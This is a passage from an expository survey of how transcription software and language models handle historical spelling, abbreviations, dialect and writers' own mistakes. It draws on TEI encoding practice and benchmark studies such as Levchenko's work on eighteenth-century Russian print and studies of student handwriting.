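A display program can print the original form from every pair, which gives the diplomatic line "my brohter recd nowt at the publick ſale", or the normalized form, which gives the reading text "my brother received nought at the public sale". It can also combine the two by type of pair. Using the corrections and expansions but keeping the old spellings gives "my brother received nowt at the publick ſale", which is close to what the first Jefferson editors would have printed.

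The tags also record whether the editor thought a form was a mistake. "Brohter" goes under "sic" and "publick" under "orig". TEI's *Example* page for the "choice" tag uses a sentence from *Gulliver's Travels* that needs both kinds of pair. In it, the emperor of Lilliput grants Gulliver enough food for 1724 of his subjects. The encoder corrects the number to 1728, the cube of 12, because Gulliver is twelve times as tall as they are. The encoder also regularizes "favour" to "favor", which only swaps British spelling for American.

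An encoder can record who made each change and a level of confidence in it. Burnard, Mueller and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to TEI simplePrint*, mark up a puzzling line from the 1600 printing of *Henry V*, where the dying Falstaff's nose is as sharp as a pen "and a Table of greene fields". They tag the original "Table" as "sic" and the correction "babbl'd" as "corr", and credit the correction to the eighteenth-century scholar Lewis Theobald. An archive could credit a change to a particular AI model in the same way. TEI still allows silent regularization, but the encoder should then list the types of change in the file's header.

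One file can't always produce a satisfactory diplomatic text. Bodard (2025), in *Diplomatic Transcriptions*, describes how EpiDoc, a version of TEI for inscriptions and papyri, generates both the diplomatic and the edited text from the same file. Changing one setting leaves abbreviations unexpanded, shows gaps where the editor restored letters, and prints everything in unspaced capitals. The output handles unusual letter shapes and partly lost letters at line ends poorly, and Bodard accepts that some specialists may want a separate diplomatic edition.

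### Automating the second step for medieval manuscripts

Tagging millions of pages by hand is impractical, so Clérice and colleagues trained a model to do the second step, which they call pre-editorial normalization. They started from CoMMA, a collection of machine transcriptions of 33,000 medieval manuscripts. The transcriptions are graphemic and keep the scribes' abbreviation signs.

To learn the task, a model needs many passages in both forms. The team got them by matching CoMMA against digital editions of Latin and Old French works. They used the program passim to find manuscript pages and edition pages that shared at least five uncommon ten-character sequences, and then to align the two texts character by character. They kept stretches of at least five lines in which at least 60% of the text matched, and cut these into short passages, which gave 4.67 million pairs.

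They used the pairs to train ByT5, a language model that processes text as bytes, roughly one character at a time, instead of as words or pieces of words. This suits texts with many unusual signs and inconsistent spelling. Latin pairs outnumbered Old French ones by about a hundred to one, so the team repeated the Old French pairs ten times.

Clérice and colleagues set cautious rules for normalization. A normalizer should expand abbreviations, tidy capitals and spacing, tell "u" from "v" and repair simple recognition errors. It should keep the scribe's punctuation and old spellings, such as "f" where classical Latin has "ph". In a medical text it should expand "G. dixit" to "Galenus dixit" ("Galen said"). But in a charter it should leave "S. Parisiensis" unexpanded, because the S could stand for Stephanus, Severinus or someone else. It should also leave long stretches of garbled text as they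 are, because trying to repair them risks inventing content.

For the test, a philologist corrected 588 samples from 316 manuscripts, about 64,000 words. The model's output had a CER of 6.7% and a WER of 20.7%. It did slightly better in Latin (6.3% and 19.6%) than in Old French (7.6% and 23.8%). An earlier ByT5 model, trained on a single Latin work, had a CER of 64.8%. Llama 3 8B, a small general model that received only written instructions, scored 139.9%. An error rate can exceed 100% when a model adds a lot of text that isn't in the reference. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

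A WER of 20.7% means roughly one word in five still needs correcting. Some of these errors come from the first step, where the recognition software behind CoMMA gets nearly one character in ten wrong. Others come from the normalizer. In Latin, it tended to use the classical "ph" and "-tio-" instead of the medieval "f" and "-cio-", against the rules of the task. In Old French, it replaced local spellings with the most common forms in its training data.

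The model probably learned to do this from the editions it was trained on, whose editors had regularized spelling far more heavily in Old French than in Latin. In a typical Old French training pair, about half the words differed between manuscript and edition even though the manuscript had no abbreviation sign there. In Latin the figure was about a fifth, and recognition errors account for much of that.

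Keeping the graphemic text makes normalization errors easier to find. The model sometimes wrote "iustum" ("just") where the text had "iterum" ("again"). Anyone with the graphemic text can catch this without going back to the manuscript. Clérice and colleagues contrast this with systems that read and normalize in one step. One such system expanded "dia" to "diaconus" ("deacon") when the word was "diabolus" ("devil"). A reader who has only that system's transcript can't see that the scribe wrote just three letters.

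### Language models as spelling normalizers

Current general models normalize text very well when the source text is already accurate. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 7,489 words from English texts of 1500 to 1650, one at a time, with the surrounding words for context. They instructed the models to regularize spelling ("fallynge" to "falling") and expand abbreviations, but to keep old grammar such as "hath" and never to replace one word with another.

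Most models matched the human reference on more than 97% of words, and the best, GLM-5.2, reached 97.98%. Only 1,941 of the words needed changing, so a program that left every word unchanged would have scored 74%. GLM-5.2 made about 151 errors. Even if all of them were in words that needed changing, it would have got 92% of those words right.

Some of GLM-5.2's errors broke the prompt's rules, such as changing "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter" when it had been told to leave proper names alone. Other supposed errors were debatable. The reference changed "oft" to "often", although "oft" is a legitimate English word, and "Gayle" could become either "gaol" or "jail".

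Earlier methods treated normalization as translation from old spelling to new and needed training on pairs of texts. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (Domingo and Casacuberta, 2025) compared four such methods on seventeenth-century Spanish and eighteenth-century Slovene. Two were language models, mT5 and mBART, trained further for the task. The other two translated character by character, one with statistics and one with a neural network. The table gives the character error rate (CER) of each method, and its first row gives the rate for the unchanged text.

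| Method | Cervantes's plays | *Don Quixote* | Slovene texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.1% | 7.9% | 21.7% |
| Statistical, by character | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Neural, by character | 1.4% | 1.9% | 26.2% |
| mT5 | 4.8% | 1.7% | 48.9% |
| mBART | 5.8% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

The small differences on *Don Quixote* are not statistically significant. On the Slovene texts, with only 3,600 training sentences, mT5's output was much further from modern standard spelling than the original text was. Statistical translation was the most dependable method overall. However, mT5 and mBART are small models from around 2020, and the comparison doesn't include any of the general models that Tichý and colleagues tested.

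*Historical German Text Normalization Using Type- and Token-Based Language Modeling* (Ehrmanntraut, 2024) describes another design, in which one model proposes a modern form for each word in German literature from about 1700 to 1900 and a second adjusts the proposals to their context.

A normalizer can pick a real word that is wrong in context. *VARD Normalization Errors*, which covers an older program for Early Modern English, lists mistakes such as "maister" becoming "moister" instead of "master", and "hir" becoming "his" instead of "her". In Domingo and Casacuberta's Spanish test, three of the four methods changed "Salid", an order to leave, into "Salí", "I left". Language models also choose wrong replacements. In *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), a benchmark of informal text in several languages, this was their most common error, ahead of changing words that needed no change.

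### What it costs to keep both

Storage is the smallest drawback of recording both versions. The marked-up line above has 280 characters, seven times as many as the plain line's 40. At that rate, a page of 2,000 characters takes up about 14 kilobytes, far less than a good image of the page. The extra tags also make a file harder to maintain. TEI acknowledges this in its discussion of names, where an editor may have to repeat the same regularized form many times.

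Recording both texts takes more labour. *Transcription, ATR and Annotation*, a chapter of a Zurich handbook on digital editions, explains that a reading version needs a correct or modern variant for every misspelled or outdated word, and a detailed account of what counts as "incorrect" or "outdated". The handbook's sample edition, of letters by the French philologist Gaston Paris, has no reading version. Its editors were preparing for a possible edition of some 27,000 pages, mainly for scholars, and decided to publish a diplomatic text beside the images. They can still add a reading version later.

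Models can do much of this labour, but their prices vary widely. Tichý and colleagues estimated that each answer cost between $0.00002 and $0.28 across their nine language tasks. At one answer per word, a 400-word page would cost from less than a cent to $112. The expensive models are hard to justify for this work because the scores were so close.

The second step will also introduce errors. Someone who reads only the normalized text may be misled by "Salí" or "moister" just as they would be by a silent correction. But the original is still there to compare, and software can list every word that changed, as VARD does while it runs. An editor can review the list, or replace the whole normalized version when a better model comes out.

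### When the first step has already changed the spelling

All of this depends on the first transcript being faithful. Suppose a vision-language model transcribes the invented letter and silently corrects two spellings to "brother" and "public". The normalizer leaves both words unchanged, and the archive stores them as the writer's own spelling. The reader is then worse off than with an ordinary transcript, because the file labels the corrected spellings as original. Neither the tags nor the normalizer can reveal the error, since both rely on the transcript rather than the image.

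One reply is to use different software for the first step. Recognition models trained on graphemic transcriptions learn to keep old spellings and abbreviation signs, and Clérice and colleagues report that these models adapt better to new kinds of documents than models trained to normalize as they read. However, they often misread more characters, as on the Uruguayan files, and the normalizer then has to correct those errors where it can.

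Separate steps also make a bad first transcript easier to replace, provided the archive knows there is a problem. If the file records which model produced each version and links every line to its place on the image, as the Zurich handbook recommends, the archive can redo the transcription with better software and then run the normalizer again.

The share of words that a normalizer changes could give a rough warning of silent modernization. In the texts that Tichý and colleagues used, 26% of words needed a change. If a normalizer changes only 2% of the words in a transcript of a letter from 1580, either the writer's spelling was remarkably modern or the transcription model modernized it. The expected share would vary with the date, the language and the writer's schooling, so an archive would need comparable texts to judge by. The check would miss a model that corrects only an occasional word.

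For those cases, someone has to look at the pages. An archive could have a person transcribe a random sample exactly, count how often the machine's "original" has a standard spelling where the page has a different one, and publish that rate in the file's header. The rate wouldn't correct any individual transcript, but it would give a linguist some idea of how many instances of "publick" a search has missed.

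## What models do to historical spelling

*Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), by Maria Levchenko of the University of Bologna, compares machine transcripts letter by letter with 1,030 printed pages from 428 Russian books of 1750 to 1800. The scans came from a restricted collection at the National Library of Russia, and nobody had put transcripts of them online, so the models could not have memorized the text. For the reference text, Levchenko had a trained recognizer produce a draft, and an expert corrected every page, keeping the old spelling and the printers' mistakes.

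Levchenko gave the pages to 11 vision-language models from 2024 and 2025, all from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Her companion paper, *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), prints the prompts, which all include an instruction to preserve the old orthography. The models made the changes described below despite that instruction.

### Letters lost in two reforms

Russian spelling of this period falls between two reforms. In 1708–1710 Peter the Great introduced the Civil font, a simpler typeface for secular books, and dropped several letters of the Church Slavonic alphabet, such as ѡ and ѧ. In 1918 the Bolsheviks abolished four more letters, along with the silent hard sign at the ends of words.

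| Old form | Name | After 1918 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ѣ | yat | е | повѣсть → повесть ("tale") |
| і | decimal i | и | лінія → линия ("line") |
| ѳ | fita | ф | орѳографія → орфография ("orthography") |
| ѵ | izhitsa | и | сѵнодъ → синод ("synod") |
| final ъ | hard sign | dropped | столъ → стол ("table") |

Levchenko also tracked ї, a form of і with two dots. It appears about eight times a page in her set of books from the 1750s to the 1770s, but by the end of the century printers were mostly using і instead. Neither reform removed ї all at once.

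### Which letters survived

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest CER of the 11 models, at 3.36%, and Llama 4 Scout had the highest, at 15.94%. Off-the-shelf recognition software did much worse on a 100-page sample, with rates from 21.55% for Tesseract to 45.96% for Surya. The best result, 1.83%, came from a TrOCR model that Levchenko trained on 575 hand-corrected pages from the same collection. She calls this an upper bound, because a model this specialized would do worse on books unlike its training pages.

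Retention rates for individual letters vary far more than these averages suggest. No model kept more than 30.3% of the ї's, and the worst two, Qwen 2.5-VL and o4-mini, kept 2.1%. Most of the rest became і. In about a fifth of cases GPT-4.1 wrote a Latin i, which looks the same on screen as the Cyrillic letter but makes a search for the Russian word fail.

The models kept ѣ and ъ much more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro preserved 91.7% of ѣ and 93.1% of ъ. The Claude models preserved 82–86% of ѣ and 68–73% of ъ, but they did not modernize all the rest. They transcribed another 16.5–18.4% of ъ as a capital Ъ, probably because eighteenth-century printers often set the small letter high on the line.

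Levchenko's figures show less modernization than she describes. She calls the loss of old letters a "modernization trap" and writes that models overwhelmingly prefer modern forms. The clearest case of modernization is replacing ѣ with е, but even the OpenAI models, which did this most often, changed only 2.3–6.1% of the ѣs. The most common change, from ї to і, doesn't produce modern Russian, since the 1918 reform abolished і too. A modernized "лїнїя" would be "линия", but the models tended to write "лінія", as a nineteenth-century printer would have.

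That change erases something historians might want to know, though one could defend it as merging two shapes of one letter, as a graphemic transcription does with the long s. Levchenko notes that scholars have barely documented the shift from ї to і, and the books she studied record it as it happened. A linguist who relied on the models' transcripts would conclude that printers had almost stopped using ї by 1750.

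### Archaic letters the page doesn't have

Some models also made the opposite error and inserted letters that Peter's reform had removed decades earlier. Levchenko calls this over-historicization. In one line, GPT-4o replaced the я in "десяти" ("ten") with a medieval letter but kept the я in the next word, "мѣсяцахъ" ("months").

The models tended to insert ѧ in reflexive verb endings and ѡ in prepositions and prefixes, where medieval scribes wrote them. Random misreading of smudged type wouldn't produce this pattern, so the models must have learned something about medieval spelling and applied it to the wrong century. OpenAI's models also added ё, which Russian printers used only from the late 1790s, so the same transcript could contain some letters too old for the book and another too new.

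Levchenko proposes two measures to capture both kinds of error. The Historical Character Preservation Rate (HCPR) is the share of the period's own letters that survive in the transcript:

HCPR = historical letters kept / historical letters in the reference

The Archaic Insertion Rate (AIR) measures how often a model inserts letters that were already obsolete when the book appeared. It is either the average number of these insertions per page or the share of pages with at least one.

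The phrase "о семъ мѣстѣ" ("about this place") has three historical letters, one ъ and two ѣ's. A model that returns "о сем мѣстѣ" keeps two of the three, for an HCPR of 67%, and inserts no archaic letters. One that returns "ѡ семъ мѣстѣ" keeps all three, for an HCPR of 100%, but makes one archaic insertion by replacing о with ѡ. Both made one edit in 12 characters, so both have a CER of 8.3%.

The table gives results for the seven models for which Levchenko counted insertions per page. The third column shows the share of historical letters each model got wrong.

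| Model | CER | Historical letters wrong | Archaic letters inserted per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36% | 9.83% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.94% | 12.86% | 1.06 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 5.81% | 16.40% | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.79% | 15.24% | 0.02 |
| o4-mini | 6.87% | 18.38% | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.32% | 15.29% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90% | 16.94% | 0.32 |

This count excludes GPT-4o, but Levchenko found archaic letters in 59% of that model's transcripts. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted only about one archaic letter per page. A proofreader could miss errors that rare, but a single ѧ could mislead someone who uses letterforms to date a text.

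### Why the error rate hides this

If a 1,500-character page contains eight instances of ї, changing all eight raises a model's CER by 8/1,500, or about 0.5 percentage points. The worst and best results in the study, 2.1% and 30.3% of ї kept, differ by only about two letters on such a page, or 0.15 points. Ordinary misreadings affect CER far more. Even the specialist's CER of 1.83% allows about 27 errors per page, so it could have lost every ї and still achieved that score.

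The loss of a common letter is easier to notice in the CER. If a model dropped every final hard sign on a page with 50 of them, the page's CER would rise by 3.3 points. But a model that loses many historical letters can still have a lower CER than one that loses fewer, if the Other model makes more errors elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 had a CER of 6.14% and Claude 3.5 had 6.79%, so an archive choosing between them on CER alone would pick Gemini, even though it got 32% of the historical letters wrong and Claude got 15% wrong.

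Scoring rules can hide even more errors. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on German city directories from 1754 to 1870 and reported a CER of 2.08% when every character counts. The CER falls to 1.27% under the paper's normalized score, which also deletes every character outside the basic English set, such as ü and the long s, and would delete all the text on a Russian page.

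### Newer models on old print

Developers have since replaced all the models Levchenko tested. RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, regularly runs new ones on five pages of a Basel advertising newspaper published from 1729 to 1844. According to RISE's *Fraktur Adverts*, the reference text keeps historical spellings and typographical errors. In its July 2026 prompt, RISE also asked for the original spelling, except that long s becomes "s". In RISE's *Benchmark Results* from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.4 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.1.

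These are excellent transcripts, but the score has the same weakness as CER. It measures how similar each advertisement is to the reference, so one changed letter barely lowers it. RISE gives the example of a notice for a "zimblich" ("fairly") well-kept viola da gamba. A model that regularizes the word to "zimlich" still scores about 99 on that notice. A score of 98.4 could therefore mean one or two changed letters in every advertisement of that length.

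Models also lose points for reasons unrelated to spelling. In one July run, Claude Opus 5 hit its output limit and returned no advertisements for one page, and the run scored 78.5. RISE's *News* reports that GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, scored 96.8 and the far stronger GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7. The newer model may be no better at copying old German print, but more likely a similarity score on five pages can't show the difference.

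The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* comes closer to what Levchenko measured. It tests models on 2,165 pages from six natural-history books in English, German, French and Latin, and gives each model two error rates. The "diplomatic" rate requires the long s, while the "reading" rate accepts a modern s. The gap between the two rates roughly indicates how often a model updates letterforms. But changing "publick" to "public" would raise both rates equally, so they would not distinguish it from any other error.

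Humphries tested Gemini 3 Pro on handwriting in late 2025 and found that its remaining errors were mostly corrections to the writer's own spelling, punctuation and capitals. He later put them at four or five a page, not counting punctuation and capitals. As models misread fewer letters, corrections can make up a growing share of the remaining errors, even if their number falls.

### Training both kinds of software on the same lines

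Levchenko's specialist model was trained on her set of books and the general models weren't, so her comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of its training. In the Helsinki comparison, Vesalainen and colleagues removed part of that difference by training both TrOCR and Qwen on the same lines of text. Qwen made fewer errors overall, and its lead was widest on black-and-white scans.

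| Test lines | Qwen CER | TrOCR CER |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60% | 1.05% |
| Colour scans | 0.50% | 0.82% |
| Black-and-white scans | 0.77% | 1.46% |

Qwen also got fewer words wrong than TrOCR, 2.5% against 3.9%. But it changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy their thoughts" to "employ their thoughts", although the lines it was trained on kept such spellings. Both models split joined letters, as in "Caesar" for "Cæsar", but TrOCR normalized little else.

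When Qwen couldn't read a word, it sometimes substituted one that fitted the grammar but changed the sense, which is a misreading rather than a spelling correction. For example, it transcribed "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced" and the "Groans of the Britains" as the "Gentleman of the Britains".

The evidence that the two models treat spelling differently is weaker than the evidence that they differ in accuracy. Once the researchers excluded the long s, the models normalized at similar overall rates. They made different kinds of changes, but the paper shows this mainly through examples. It is therefore hard to say how many historical spellings, such as "antient", a library would lose by choosing Qwen, or whether that loss would outweigh the many misreadings it would avoid.

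### Do modernized editions teach the change?

Levchenko attributes modernization to the history of Russian publishing. After 1918, editors reissued Pushkin, Tolstoy and nearly everyone else in the new spelling, and digital collections kept that spelling. These collections contain "дело" ("matter") far more often than "дѣло", so a model trained on them will be biased towards the modern form. Levchenko could not inspect any company's training data, and she concedes that the causal link is "partially inferential".

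The Helsinki result fits the idea that a model's earlier training is hard to override, since training on 195,000 lines of old spelling didn't remove Qwen's preference for "Ancient". But a model would learn to expect "ancient" from ordinary modern English, where the word is common, so modernized editions aren't needed to explain the preference. The volume of modern Russian might likewise be enough to explain what models do with ѣ.

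Other evidence suggests a cause common to models from several companies. Humphries's three-model check missed 33 errors that two Gemini models and Claude Opus all made, mostly modernized spellings and abbreviations. His newsletter Generative History reports that adding GPT-5.5 exposed 15 of them, which leaves 18 that models from all three companies made. Overlapping training text could explain these shared errors, as could training models to give helpful answers, which all three companies do.

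Gardella and colleagues noticed that Surya corrected Spanish typists' spelling less often than other vision-language models did. They suggest that Surya may be biased more strongly toward English than Spanish. That also fits an explanation based on training text, though they too are guessing what the training data contained.

The change from ї to і is harder to explain on Levchenko's account. Modernized editions would have taught the models to write и. To produce і, they must have learned from texts in the old spelling, probably nineteenth-century ones. Their training data also certainly included ї, an everyday letter in modern Ukrainian, although Levchenko argues that the models "cannot preserve what they have never learned existed". They may give ї a low probability in Russian text, or they may fail to detect its two tiny dots in the image of a whole page.

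Data cleaning could have the same effect. *TimeCapsule* (2026) kept old spellings such as "connexion" in the Victorian texts it prepared for a language model, but replaced every long s and split joined letters, so the model received neither. If someone had cleaned old Russian texts by a similar rule, they might well have merged ї with і.

Modernized editions can't explain the archaic letters either, since they don't contain any. Levchenko attributes the letters to training data that mixes church texts, imperial print and modern Russian without dates, so that a model comes to treat any unusual letter as a sign of old text in general. That would explain medieval letters in a book of 1780, but it doesn't easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted about 50 times as many archaic letters per page as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models come from the same developer and probably learned from much the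 same text, so their size or later training must matter as well.

Levchenko's results count against her argument that models can't learn to place spellings in their period unless their training text carries dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than 90% of two historical letters and inserted almost nothing archaic. When she described the period in a Russian prompt, the models kept significantly more of the letters that belonged there. Insertions also fell from 0.23 to 0.13 a page, although that drop could be due to chance.

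Modernized editions are therefore a plausible cause of the change from ѣ to е, but that change is a small part of what the models did to these books. Levchenko suggests training a model on passages labelled with their year of publication, which would test whether missing dates cause the archaic insertions. Researchers could test the effect of modernized editions by training two small models on the same books, one with the original spelling and the other with modern spelling, and comparing how often each changes ѣ to е on pages that neither has seen.

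## Dialect, writers' own mistakes and shortened words

Most readers of a novel from 1780 lose nothing they need if a transcription changes ѣ to е. Corrections are a bigger problem for a teacher marking an essay, who is looking for the mistakes, and for a folklorist who wants to know how a village told its stories.

### Students' mistakes

In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested 13 systems on 77,572 images of handwritten English, Chinese and mathematics. About 31,000 of the images show student work: 874 Chinese compositions and 30,522 pieces of mathematics cut from more than 6,000 answer sheets. More than 50 annotators wrote reference transcripts for these images, keeping misspellings and miscopied numbers but omitting anything the writer crossed out. The other 46,000 images came with labels from public collections, so the rule about keeping mistakes covers only 40% of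 the set.

Guo and colleagues prompted each system to convert the text and formulas to Markdown, a simple formatting code, and add nothing else. The prompt did not mention mistakes. They give examples where two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B, returned correct text or formulas in place of students' errors. They also saw models insert plausible steps into a calculation. For a mathematics teacher, that may be worse than a corrected number, because the student appears to have written reasoning that isn't on the page.

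They don't count these repairs. They cite character error rates above 100% as numerical support, such as DeepSeek-VL2's 133.85% on Chinese handwriting. But a rate that high means the model added a lot of text, whereas correcting a wrong digit takes one edit. A model stuck repeating itself would score just as badly without repairing anything.

The other error rates don't help much either. The best system overall, Qwen3-VL-8B, had a character error rate of 30.9%, but the researchers had made the test harder by discarding public images that Qwen2.5-VL-72B read easily. Current models are also much stronger than the ones they tested.

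Islam, Doumbouya and colleagues (2024), in *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education*, counted repairs in handwritten computer programs. They collected photographs of 55 short Python programs. Eleven contained a logical mistake of the kind beginners make, and the researchers wrote most of those themselves. They compared ordinary OCR, a vision-language model (GPT-4V), and OCR followed by a language model that cleaned up the text without seeing the photograph.

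| Method | Character errors, all 55 programs | Mistakes repaired, 11 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OCR alone | 30.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4V | 6.0% | 5% |
| Azure OCR, indentation step, simple clean-up | 5.3% | 9% |
| Azure OCR, indentation step, three-step clean-up | 8.5% | 0% |

The 9% represents a single program. To test whether a number was odd, the student had written "number / 2 != 0" instead of "number % 2 != 0" (in Python, the percent sign gives the remainder of a division). The language model corrected this mistake although its prompt forbade fixing logical errors. The three-step version told the model to correct OCR errors first and then undo any logical or indentation fixes it had made. It left the student's mistake uncorrected but still transcribed the line wrongly, because it kept Azure's misreading of the division sign as a 1.

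Eleven programs are too few to establish a rate. A method that repaired a fifth of all mistakes would still repair none of eleven about one time in twelve. One program in eleven is 9%, so the 5% for GPT-4V must be some kind of average, perhaps over several runs. The count also leaves out spelling. Islam and colleagues excluded misspelled variable names and missing colons, reasoning that a teacher would often just show the student the correction.

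Two other studies of student work suggest that models are biased toward correct answers. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026), researchers asked models questions about children's drawn solutions. One child had drawn 12 squares, but the model answered nine, the number in a correct solution. The task was question answering, so this is only indirect evidence about transcription. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), a student uploaded a page sideways, and the model produced a correct answer from it that the student hadn't written.

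### What a repair does to a mark

Automatic marking often uses one program to transcribe the student's page and another to mark the transcript. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an earlier project that marked 252 thermodynamics exams in roughly this way. If a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the transcript has 56, the student gets full marks and nobody explains the mistake. A student who wrote 56 but whose transcript has 58 loses a mark and has a reason to complain.

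In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often transcription errors affect marks. Six models transcribed 513 handwritten solutions from a university course on electric circuits, and GPT-5.1 marked every transcript. At least one error appeared in 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts and in 85% of those by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model. Most errors did not affect the marking, but 7.6% of Gemini's and 19.6% of Qwen's did. Gemini also made far fewer errors overall, so this works out at roughly 24 harmful errors for Gemini and 280 for Qwen.

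Sun and colleagues don't separate repairs from misreadings. They report that transcription errors mainly took away marks students had earned, which suggests that most were misreadings. To fix this, they check every solution that lost marks in the first round. On a separate set of solutions transcribed by GPT-5.1, this raised exact agreement with the expert's deductions from 67% to 76%, and a person had to re-mark only 4.4% of the work.

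That check would miss many repairs. If a transcript has corrected a student's only mistake, the solution loses no marks and isn't checked again. Real mistakes could also go unpenalized in the second round, because the marking model is told to ignore anything flagged as a likely transcription error. Sun and colleagues recognize that students' mistakes and transcription errors can be hard to tell apart, and they send doubtful cases to a teaching assistant.

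The reference transcripts in both of these large datasets may also contain silent corrections, because people made the transcripts by correcting a model's draft. If someone overlooked a writer's mistake that the model had silently corrected, the correction stayed in the reference, and a tested model that made the same correction would be scored as accurate. Guo and colleagues had two rounds of human checking, which reduces this risk but probably doesn't remove it.

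### Learners' and children's writing

Researchers who study language learning collect learners' mistakes. *Enriching the Korean Learner Corpus with Multi-reference Annotations and Rubric-Based Scoring* (2025) explains that such collections let them analyse errors, trace stages of development and describe "interlanguage", the version of a new language that a learner has built so far. A learner of English who writes "goed" has understood how the past tense usually works, but if a model changes this to "went" in the transcript, the learner seems to have memorized the exception.

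Young children's misspellings can also show how they hear words. A child who writes "chrain" for "train" has noticed that the start of the word sounds like "ch". A teacher would want to see that, but a model that returns "train" hides it and makes it look as though the child can already spell the word.

Inconsistent correction could distort this research more than uniform correction would. A model is likely to fix some types of mistake more often than others, so a comparison between types, or between age groups that make different mistakes, could come out wrong. If the model instead fixed half of all mistakes at random, a researcher could double the count. In an example Gardella and colleagues give from the Uruguayan police and military files, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes", which is probably just a slip for "permanentes". "Avejas" is presumably "abejas" ("bees") spelled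 by ear, since b and v sound alike in Spanish, so the model removed the more informative mistake, which was a clue to the typist's schooling.

Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, found that models are also poor at correcting misspelled words in images when asked to. The mistakes that models leave alone may therefore be ones they failed to detect. The evidence on learners' and children's spelling so far consists of examples. Guo and colleagues' student compositions could be used to measure how often models correct such spelling, if someone marked which characters are mistakes and counted how many each model changed.

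### Dialect

Dialect spelling can record how people spoke. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect collections with language models, gives the example of the Gulf Arabic form "chinna". Standardizing it to "kinna" removes the "ch", which reflects the local pronunciation. Under the guidelines, projects should therefore keep the raw spelling, the normalized spelling and a record of the rule that connects them, including whether the change is reversible.

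Some languages have no standard spelling to convert to. *Modeling Orthographic Variation in Occitan's Dialects* (2024) deals with Occitan, a Romance language spoken mainly in southern France, whose dialects differ in spelling as well as vocabulary. A model that "corrects" a page of Occitan has to choose one region's form over another's. It may well choose the form most common in its training text, as the Old French normalizer did.

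The most direct evidence about folklore comes from Slovenia. *Comparing OCR Pipelines for Folkloristic Text Digitization* (Machidon and Machidon, 2025) tests two methods on typewritten folk tales, a nineteenth-century newspaper and a children's magazine. The first used olmOCR, a vision-language model that reads the page image. The second used Tesseract to read the page, then ChatGPT-4 to correct errors in Tesseract's output, including broken words and bad spacing.

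ChatGPT-4 sometimes replaced dialect and archaic words, for example "storjice" ("stories") with the standard "zgodbe". In a newspaper passage about livestock breeding, it changed "kakoršne" ("such as") to "kakršne" and "herbta" ("back") to "hrbta", although Tesseract had read both old spellings correctly. It also changed "vprežno" ("draught", describing animals) to "prebavne" ("digestive"). The newspaper helped to standardize written Slovene, so its older spellings are part of the history of that standard.

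These changes don't show what a model does when it transcribes from an image. ChatGPT-4 had only Tesseract's text, and its task was to correct errors. It couldn't be sure from the text alone whether "storjice" was a dialect word or a misreading of "zgodbe", though the two look nothing alike. Machidon and Machidon saw no modernizing changes in the children's magazine, where the language was modern and the scans were clean.

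On the folk tales, olmOCR was more faithful than the two-step method, but it made errors even in the short sample that the researchers print, about a storyteller from the Resia valley, just over the border in Italy. It changed the village name "Stolvizza" to "Stolvisca" and the ending of another word from "tawa" to "tava". The second change could be regularization, because standard Slovene has no w, but it could equally be a misreading. ChatGPT-4 did worse on the same lines. Tesseract had read "Reziji" ("Resia") as "neziji", which ChatGPT-4 changed to "Medžiji".

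Models can standardize dialect on request. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to turn Greek dialect proverbs into standard Greek. This doesn't show how often models do so unasked. The Slovene study gives examples but no rate, and text recognition researchers have generally paid little attention to dialect. *AtlasOCR* (2026), which introduces a model for Moroccan Arabic, notes that earlier Arabic systems focused on the standard language. An archive with regional material therefore has no published figure to help it choose a model.

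### Abbreviations

A word can be short on the page because the writer abbreviated it or reached the end of the line, or because the edge of the page is missing. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | On the page | Diplomatic transcription | Silent completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer abbreviated | yr obt servt | yr obt servt | your obedient servant |
| The line ended | to- / morrow | to- / morrow | tomorrow |
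| The edge is missing | at the publ | at the publ[…] | at the public |

Published scores mostly don't show how models handle abbreviations in English letters. In *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort transcription errors into major and minor. The minor group includes "alternative/modernized spellings or contractions with the same meaning", along with stray capitals, small misspellings and formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the page images, made about 1.7 minor errors per document of two or three pages, but the published figures don't show how many were expanded or modernized words. The researchers also transcribed Jeremy Bentham's manuscripts and a charity's minutes from 1889 to 1938, where abbreviations are more likely, but they sorted errors only for modern handwriting.

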